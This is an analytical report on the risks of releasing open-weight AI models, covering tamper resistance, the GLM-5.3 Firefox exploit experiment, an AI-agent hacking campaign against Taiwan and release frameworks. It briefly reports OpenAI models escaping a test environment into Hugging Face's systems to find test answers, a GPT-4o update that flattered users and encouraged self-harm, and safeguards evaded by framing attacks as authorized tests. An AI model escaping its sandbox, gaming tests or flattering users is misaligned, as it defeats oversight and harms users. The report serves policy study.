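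One approach, circuit breaking, changes the activations that pass between the model's layers. The developer trains the model so that text on a dangerous subject produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while those for ordinary text stay the same. The model can then no longer process the dangerous subject properly. In a refinement called latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour while training the model to behave well anyway.

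Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering when O'Brien and colleagues didn't change the weights. It also blocked many of the questions that were accompanied by an abstract containing the answer, where filtering had failed. But it held up much less well under fine-tuning. Combining the two defences gave the best results across the attacks, although no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

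Other methods have similar problems. O'Brien and colleagues left out the well-known method TAR because it is expensive and delicate. Earlier evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning tends to obscure dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and very little further training has defeated even the best methods. They also warn that tests can overstate how durable a defence is.

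Casper and colleagues argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning. The realistic goal is therefore to make them need a lot of both. By that standard, filtering training data is clearly better than tamper-resistant training, though neither yet takes much data or fine-tuning to undo at the model sizes researchers have tested.

Some researchers want to remove the need for such resistance. During pre-training, they steer knowledge of a dangerous subject into a small group of parameters, which they delete before release. The developer keeps the full model for trusted users and gives everyone else the reduced one. Tse and colleagues say this has been proven only at small scale. Encrypted weights that run only with authorization are at an even earlier stage.

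### Losing safeguards by accident

A company can weaken a model's safeguards without intending to. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own customer-service records, the adapted model may refuse fewer dangerous requests than the original, even if the records contain nothing harmful. Tse and colleagues cite research that found this effect with harmless, commonly used datasets.

A likely reason is that post-training often changes a model only superficially. The underlying abilities remain, and later training for any purpose can disturb the behaviour that hides them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous subject because they had none hidden for the new training to uncover.

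The developer's safety tests therefore apply only to the model it released. A company that adapts the model has to test the model's refusals again, and may not know this. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune their hosted models, which creates the same problem, but the provider can still filter the adapted model's inputs and outputs.

### Watermarks and fixes

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect but is too faint for readers to notice. A hosted service can add one to everything its model writes, but someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the software that adds it. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, though later changes to the weights can remove it.

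Another kind of mark identifies the model itself, so investigators can trace an altered copy back to the original. People can defeat these marks too, with some effort. Tse and colleagues still consider both kinds useful because they make anonymous misuse harder and help researchers study how AI-written material spreads. However, the absence of a watermark is not evidence that a person wrote a text.

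Developers also cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Old copies, and any products built on them, would have kept the flaw.

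## How much does open release add to the risk of misuse?

In computer security, open release has added a real risk. GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on current software for about $1,000 each, and nobody can take it away from people who use it to do so. Some closed models could do similar work months earlier, but their developers limit who may use them for it. There is less evidence in biology, and most of it is older. Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe in either field to an open-weight model.

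### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

A new model that writes convincing scam emails, for instance, adds little if dozens of free models already write them well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, break the assessment into six steps:

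1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how the model would help.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without the open model.
3. List the defences that already limit it.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes the harm easier or more common than search engines, older software and closed models do.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
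6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

When they checked earlier research against these steps, they found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A study showing that a model gives harmful advice is weak evidence of marginal risk unless the researchers also check what people could find without the model. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

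The result also depends on what counts as already available. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. If Opus 4.6 counts as already available, GLM-5.2 added almost no new ability. But an attacker who uses Opus 4.6 has to get past Anthropic's filters and may lose the account, so GLM-5.2 did add ability for people those controls would have stopped.

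### The Firefox experiment

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so security fixes appear in the source code before the new version reaches users. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can study a fix, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack people who still have the old version.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks from public security fixes. For each of six Firefox releases, the researchers gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on release day. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version and then let it work alone. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so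 the model first had to recognize which changes mattered for security. It then had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases, covering every version current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A real attacker could have used the same access to steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

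Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker might not need all of that, but would probably have to spend more than $1,000 to succeed.

The published fixes were also not enough by themselves against the most recent versions of Firefox. To get through the browser's several layers of protection, the model needed another, unpublished flaw, which it found by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Nobody knows whether the same approach would work against that version, though the researchers expect it to be substantially harder.

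Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic has also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, on Chrome flaws that were already public. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model combined two of these flaws into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. This task was easier than Epoch AI's because the model started from flaws others had found.

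### How much of the Firefox risk comes from open weights

Closed models already had this ability. Anthropic reports that its restricted Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that its public models could build some too with their safeguards switched off. This result isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted fixes and Epoch AI counted whole releases. Anthropic's test of both models on ExploitBench gives a better comparison. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion.

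The release of GLM-5.3 therefore mainly changed who could exploit the patch gap. Before the release, doing so required either expert skill and time or access to a leading closed model without its safeguards.

But Epoch AI didn't run the weights on its own machines. It used hosting companies and Z.ai's own service, and none of them refused or intervened. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. The experiment shows the danger of hosting a capable model without effective safeguards, which would be just as great with a closed model. Open weights make the problem permanent, because even if every host began blocking such work, an attacker could rent a server and run a copy.

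Researchers have not yet measured the marginal risk. To estimate it, they would have to give the same budget to comparable people using either older tools or a closed model with its safeguards on, and count how many succeeded. Nobody has published that comparison for Firefox.

Browser makers have adapted fairly quickly. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September, and both Firefox and Chrome now send out updates weekly. According to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla announced on 29 October that it would stagger some fixes. An attacker who needs to break through two layers of protection would then be less likely to find hints about both at once. Mozilla also keeps some tests private until the update is out, because they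 can reveal how to trigger a flaw.

Weekly updates can still leave devices exposed for several days, and GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI is more worried about phones and internet routers, whose updates often take weeks or months. Keeping their source code secret may not protect them for long. Anthropic's Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source code. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can also build attacks without it.

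### Small additions across many releases

The main objection to marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. Each new model may look harmless beside the last one, and after its release it becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that every release raises the expected harm by 5% over what was already available. After ten releases the total has risen by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

although no single release looked alarming. The 5% is invented, but Tse and colleagues accept that the problem is real.

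The usual reply is that a developer decides about one model at a time, and withholding a model protects hardly anyone if an equally capable one is already public. Tse and colleagues propose handling the combined risk from many releases separately, by having developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capability has changed the level at which release is acceptable. Developers could also compare each model both with its latest rivals and with what was available at a fixed date.

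This reply works for a single developer, but it leaves nobody responsible for the total risk, because Z.ai and Moonshot can each point to the other's models. Some releases also bring more than a small increase in capability, as GLM-5.3's jump on ExploitBench showed.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had broken into an Asian government's systems over four days in early July. The Financial Times identified the government as Taiwan's. The table shows what each party has confirmed, based on The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* and Tom's Hardware's account of Dream's findings.

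| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Attackers abroad combined manual work with AI agents to attack government agencies in July | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| The agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records | Dream |
| The operator probably had a connection to China | Dream, mainly from the language of the files |
| The agents ran on an open-weight model | Nobody, because Dream could not identify the model |

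The security company Tenable says in its analysis, *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, that the ministry confirmed the number of accounts and records. The ministry's statement, as The Straits Times reports it, does not include those figures.

In this case, which people often cite as an example of the misuse of open AI, "open" refers to the agent software. The attackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs that let a language model carry out a task in many steps. Both programs can use either a closed model or a downloaded one. The files reportedly show that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the break-in an authorized test, but that doesn't establish which kind of model they used, because both kinds have safeguards.

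A closed model could probably have done the same. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Tenable found that the Taiwan attack used familiar methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and that the agents mainly made it faster and allowed several lines of attack at once. The security researcher Cris Thomas told Reuters that people still chose the target and set the goal.

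A lesser-known case is more relevant to open-weight models. In July the security firm Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking individual who had connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model and used it to search for vulnerable systems automatically. The same person stole data from three targets, but did so manually. Even here, it is unclear whether the person ran a downloaded copy of the model or used DeepSeek's hosted service.

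### The gpt-oss study and biological weapons

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately trained it on hacking challenges. They then compared the altered models with other open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time.

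The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. It may have slightly increased the biology capability available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well. Zhang overstates the study's conclusion by writing that it found that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

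These results supported the release by the standard of marginal risk. They also show how the baseline changes as companies release new models, since part of the case for gpt-oss was that two Chinese companies had published similar models only weeks or months before.

The study leaves several things open:

- The best models scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts. A test on which everyone does about equally well says little about which model is more dangerous.
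- Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. The study doesn't show whether a person with gpt-oss would succeed at something they would otherwise fail at.
- The "worst case" is the worst that OpenAI's team achieved in 2025. Later attackers can use better training methods and better agent software on the same weights.
- OpenAI ran the study on its own product and had an interest in the outcome, although it deserves credit for attempting a test that most developers skip.

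Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, and the public evidence on biology has not kept up. The closest thing to a later comparison is SaferAI's finding, reported by The Next Web, that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks.

If that is right, the reassurance from 2025 may no longer apply. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It could not show that the model would help, either. An open-weight model at about the same level would raise the same doubt, with no company monitoring its use. Nobody has published a worst-case study of a GLM model in biology to compare with OpenAI's.

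### Who could make use of the weights?

The added risk varies by type of attacker. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups by skill and resources. The last column of the table is an inference from the evidence in this field, since nobody has measured it.

| Group | What they can do with a model | What open weights probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run it unchanged, use published jailbreaks, or download a copy that someone else has altered | Models that no longer refuse, though mostly small ones unless they pay a host |
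| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on a single server | The most in computer security, because the model supplies expertise they lack |
| Professional teams | Retrain it fully and build agent systems around it | More attacks with the same staff, and no provider watching |
| Well-resourced groups | Draw on data, expertise and computing power comparable to a developer's | Secrecy and lower costs, but fewer abilities they could not get elsewhere |

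Ordinary users can download copies of an open model that professional teams have altered, so developers can't judge the risk of a release by what its least skilled users could do to the model on their own.

Zhang argues that an evaluation should state in advance what kind of attacker it assumes, including their technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time. The Firefox experiment shows why. Epoch AI set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and $1,000 is within reach of almost any criminal. But its researchers already knew that the patch gap existed and could build a setup to exploit it. A complete beginner would have had neither advantage before Epoch AI published the results.

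The price of computing matters less in biology because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice, which downloading a model doesn't provide. Open weights would therefore probably help a trained biologist more than a beginner, though this too is untested.

### Attackers and defenders

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*, they were looking for the answers to the test. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for the investigation because the leading American models declined to help.

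Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that can stop one such attack can stop millions more. Z.ai argued similarly when it announced GLM-5.3, saying that the world needs an "open shield" as well as open targets. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. He thinks developers should never publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

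The Hugging Face case shows that open-weight models can help defenders when closed ones refuse. But Hugging Face is an AI company with staff who know how to use such a model, so the case is weak evidence about whether hospitals could do the same. Hugging Face would also have needed GLM-5.2 less if the American companies had had a quick way to recognize a legitimate investigator.

Figures on patching support Papadatos. Companies took a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon's annual data breach report, cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Dream saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aim it at government customers. A company that took the median time to patch would have been exposed to that exploit for about six weeks.

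Mozilla is more hopeful. With early access to Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. In its view, if AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can fix them before anyone exploits them.

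Later events make this look too optimistic, at least for now. GLM-5.3 found a previously unknown flaw in Firefox several versions later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which is available only to selected specialists, then found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated critical. Mozilla had already searched the code with several generations of leading models. Each new model has so far found flaws that the previous ones missed, and Firefox has a far better security team than most software has.

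The lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found in computer security gives defenders time to act on such discoveries. If they find a flaw early in that period, even a company with the median delay can install the fix before an open-weight model of equal ability appears. The post *a year to fix security*, on the personal blog jyn.dev, argues that time was already running out when GLM-5.3-Flash was released, because the model made dangerous hacking cheap. It also argues that installing the fixes is harder than finding the flaws.

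But the lag helps defenders much less during the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation. Every fix that Mozilla publishes gives attackers a clue to a flaw they might not have known about, and an open-weight model months behind the frontier can now identify the flaw from that clue. Repairing more flaws means publishing more clues, so installing updates quickly matters more than it used to.

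It is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more overall. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. The answer most plausibly depends on how fast software gets its updates. Browsers that update themselves every week may well end up safer, while routers, phones and hospital systems are likely to become easier targets before they improve.

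### Harm so far

Confirmed harm from open-weight language models is limited, and much of the best-known misuse involves closed or unidentified models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. Trend Micro describes a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies around the end of 2025 with an AI agent's help and stole data from some of them.

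Most of the public evidence about GLM and misuse concerns criminals' interest in the model. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios reported that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. These discussions show that criminals are willing to try the model, but not that they have succeeded in misusing it.

The record also makes closed models look worse than they are compared with open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI can see misuse on their own services and sometimes publish what they find, while Z.ai can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy of GLM. The Taiwan campaign came to light because its files turned up in an online archive, and Unit 42 found the individual with the DeepSeek model because a badly configured program had exposed the whole workspace. Attackers who kept their files hidden would be much harder to find.

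Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse should not count as evidence of safety. This is largely right, especially for the newest models. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about 14 weeks by early December 2026. Even if the release had made a catastrophic attack likely once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be

e^(−14/52) ≈ 76%

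Capable open-weight models have been available since 2022, and if they had made mass harm easy, somebody would probably have caused it by now. That is mild evidence about the older models, which could not do what GLM-5.3 can. An attack that takes months to prepare would be especially unlikely to have happened yet. The absence of a catastrophe so far also doesn't mean that one must be on its way.

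## How do developers decide whether to release weights?

Each developer decides for itself, mostly based on its own tests and commercial interests. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, but published almost nothing about what it learned in that time. It has since helped write a framework for such decisions, which covers sensible considerations but sets no numerical threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

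### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios, selected security partners got access in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai planned to widen this group and to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. Z.ai promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards.

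Sources differ on when other customers could use the model. Tse and colleagues write that wider access and the programming interface came after the partners' evaluation. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* says the model was available through Z.ai's coding products and programming interface from the day of the announcement. Both could be right if the partners started before the announcement.

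Z.ai announced the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3* by the Italian firm noze dates the files to 25 August, which would make the delay eleven days.

It is hard to tell what Z.ai changed in the meantime. At launch it described three protections: software that screens risky requests, software that monitors the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai says it added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, contains no results from this. The card describes the benchmark settings in detail, including which websites the model could reach, but has no refusal rates, no tests of altered weights, and no information on whether the partners' findings led to any changes.

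The published safeguards were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari adds that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals further by altering the weights, and the model kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, and it can put filters around Claude that nobody can force on a downloaded model. Even so, a success rate of at least 64% suggests that two weeks of work did little to make the refusals robust.

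The delay was also too short to help defenders much. Only 53 of the 2,436 flaws that Z.ai had found in open-source projects were public when it announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai was withholding the rest while it notified the projects. Some projects may have fixed their flaws quietly, but companies took a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, about three times as long as Z.ai's delay. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could use the model to look for the same flaws.

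Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 a month earlier shows how outsiders can use such a delay. Moonshot began hosting the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released, so the two government institutes had results before the release became irreversible. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the weights were released.

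Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay is therefore a useful precedent, even if it achieved little.

### The smaller model and the closed ones

Z.ai did not delay GLM-5.3-Flash in the same way. It had tested the model anonymously on public platforms as Ox Alpha. On 27 August TechNode reported that Z.ai had revealed the model's identity and released the weights together. The weights came under the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded Flash nearly five times as often as the larger model, according to noze.

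Flash can also build working attacks, as Anthropic's Chrome test showed, and it is cheaper to run. A smaller model may deserve lighter checks, but a policy based on hacking ability should have covered both models unless Z.ai had evidence that Flash was much weaker, and Z.ai has published none.

The security review in GLM-5.3's licence covers only the largest hosting companies, although customers of smaller hosts could do the same damage. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

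OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen restrictions with no planned end. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organizations it has vetted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published four days before the GLM-5.3 announcement, introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of access for approved defenders. Both companies can withdraw access, but they decide who counts as a defender. Z.ai argued that this leaves out smaller security teams and open-source maintainers.

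OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August in *The Defender's Window*, warning that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name GLM-5.3, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that he linked to the model's launch page.

Brockman urged companies to use AI to find and fix their own flaws before attackers did. He did not ask Z.ai to keep the weights private. He gave the example of his personal website, which he had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, to check. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, though he says competitors' tools would also work.

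*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may exceed the threat. It cites Kimi K3's failure to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. This is reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark.

### The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI

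Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework in November 2026. It applies to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues propose judging a release on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and the developer cannot see how |
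| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and the model itself | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible without added safeguards | The relevant level is what a well-resourced group could reach by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can use the model too |

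The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A release is unacceptable when it creates more risk than that. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release today but acceptable in two years, if software updates became much faster by then.

The framework sets lower capability thresholds for open models because a hosted service can reduce the risk of misuse. As a hypothetical example, if a service's filters and account bans stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse, releasing the same model's weights would make successful misuse ten times as common, assuming the number of attempts stays the same. To keep the harm at the same level, the developer would have to release a less capable model instead. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, but they add that thresholds might rise over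 time if the wider community gets good at finding threats.

The developer then puts the model into one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Restrict access or release in stages |
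| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

Tse and colleagues say that if a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its release, the response must come from the wider ecosystem, such as the sites that distribute the weights.

### Applying the framework to GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not assess it on the four dimensions. There is enough public evidence to attempt a rough assessment.

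1. Enabling capability is high. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench as released. The framework calls for a worst-case test after hostile fine-tuning, and Z.ai has published none. Nor does the framework give a score that would be too high.
2. The deployment environment offers little protection. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, neither the hosting companies nor Z.ai's own service stopped the model from building attacks. The framework has no scale for this.
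3. The threat sources include everyone from ordinary users to states. The full model needs a server, but renting one or paying a host is cheap enough for many criminals. The framework does not say how to weigh many weak attackers against a few strong ones.
4. Resilience is uneven. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, while many routers and phones wait for months. The framework offers no way to combine these into one level, or to subtract it from the risk.

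The framework also compares the model with the best closed models to decide how much testing it needs. Models that surpass them need the most testing, including an outside audit. Models level with them need standard tests, and models well below them need only simple ones. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind at building attacks. The framework does not specify which result should count.

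The yellow zone fits GLM-5.3 best. Z.ai's delay implies that it did not consider the model green on 14 August, and whether the model had crossed a red line depends on a companion document that defines those lines. But a staged release, like a green one, ends with public weights. To justify that last step, Z.ai would need to show that the remaining risk had become acceptable, and no published evidence shows this. Tse and colleagues say that the risk remaining after release depends largely on how durable the safety training is, and Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safety training easy to get around.

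The lack of numbers is partly deliberate. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each dimension, and accept that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions. Fixed scores would also go out of date quickly, since benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. But a framework this flexible can justify almost any decision after the fact. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing their limits before testing a model and the results afterwards.

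### Loss of control

The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and mention no disagreement about this.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had kept the models' weights private, but that did not prevent the escape.

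There is also reason to doubt the claim, because nobody can shut down or correct every copy of an open model that begins to behave dangerously, whereas the developer of a closed model can do so for all its users. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for ordinary flaws. They warn that many products can inherit the same fault from one open model, including an ability to deceive the systems that monitor it. The same reasoning presumably applies to loss of control. But open weights also let outsiders look for dangerous behaviour, as Apollo Research did with GLM-5.3.

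The lack of evidence probably reflects a lack of research. It is a fair reason not to claim that open release increases the risk of loss of control, but the framework should still discuss that risk. Omitting it is also inconsistent, because the red lines the framework adopts from its companion document include loss of control.

### Alternatives to a full release

Tse and colleagues take several alternatives from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and others for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The table combines these alternatives with the proposals of Özcan and colleagues. Its last two columns are partly inference.

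| Alternative | How it works | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research access | Approved people study the model on machines the developer controls | Outside scrutiny, and the power to cut off access | Independence from the developer, and private use on one's own machines |
| Gated download | Approved people receive the weights | Full freedom to study and adapt the model | Control over the copies, so one leak can make the gate useless |
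| Staged release | Access widens in steps, with the weights last | A chance to find problems while the developer can still stop | Early access for most people, and all control after the last step |
| Delay for defenders | Selected defenders use the model first, and the weights follow once they have fixed what it finds | Nearly all the benefits of openness, but later | Months of use, and the point of waiting if a rival publishes an equal model |

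Özcan and colleagues compare gated downloads to the UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to medical data under security rules. For less trusted users, they suggest sandboxes, where users can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. Both cost money to run because somebody has to check applicants and monitor use.

Setting up a process for screening applicants is easy, but deciding whom to trust is harder. Z.ai took applications for its security partnership through an online form. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page, reproduces the form as a gated download in which a person reviews each request. Strict criteria would probably exclude the small security teams that Z.ai said it wanted to help, while loose criteria would give attackers access.

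A delay to give defenders time would have had to last much longer than two weeks. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

The argument that a rival will publish an equally capable model anyway is weak in this case. Kimi K3, the strongest open rival on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, scored only 32.2%, and Epoch AI still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on security tests in October. Delaying the release by another month or more would therefore have withheld an ability that no other public weights offered, but defenders without access to the closed models would also have had to wait.

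Özcan and colleagues raise the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any form of open release. Most of the world would then depend on a few companies or governments for the most capable AI. They think keeping such models closed may still be the safest course, especially if governments and independent experts agree.

### Why companies open and close their models

Giving away a model can make business sense for a company that sells hosting, support or other products that people use with it, because free models increase demand for those products. They also make it harder for competitors to charge for similar models. Özcan and colleagues list other motives, including a belief in open science and the hope that outsiders will find flaws the developer missed. National interests matter too. The French company Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to gain more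 independence in AI.

Keeping a model's weights private lets the developer be the only seller and hides its methods from competitors. It also lets the developer limit misuse, so developers often have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold weights.

OpenAI has changed course more than once. It published GPT-2's weights in 2019 after a delay, then kept its main language models closed for almost six years. In 2025 it announced a new open-weight model and said it would test the model under its own safety rules. It postponed the release in July, citing safety, and published the model, gpt-oss, in August after studying worst-case misuse. Two days later it launched the closed GPT-5, which was much more capable. OpenAI could therefore attract developers who wanted open weights without giving away its main product. Its safety tests also supported the release, so the decision doesn't show whether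 commercial interest or safety mattered more.

Competition weakens the incentive to be cautious. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek updated R1, which had public weights and beat Opus 4 on a general performance index. That index doesn't measure how useful a model is for making weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But a company that holds back a model for safety can lose customers to one that hasn't run the same tests.

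A safety policy is not enough if outsiders cannot check whether the developer followed it. Meta had published a safety framework by the time it released Llama 4's weights in 2025, but it did not publish an assessment of the model against that framework.

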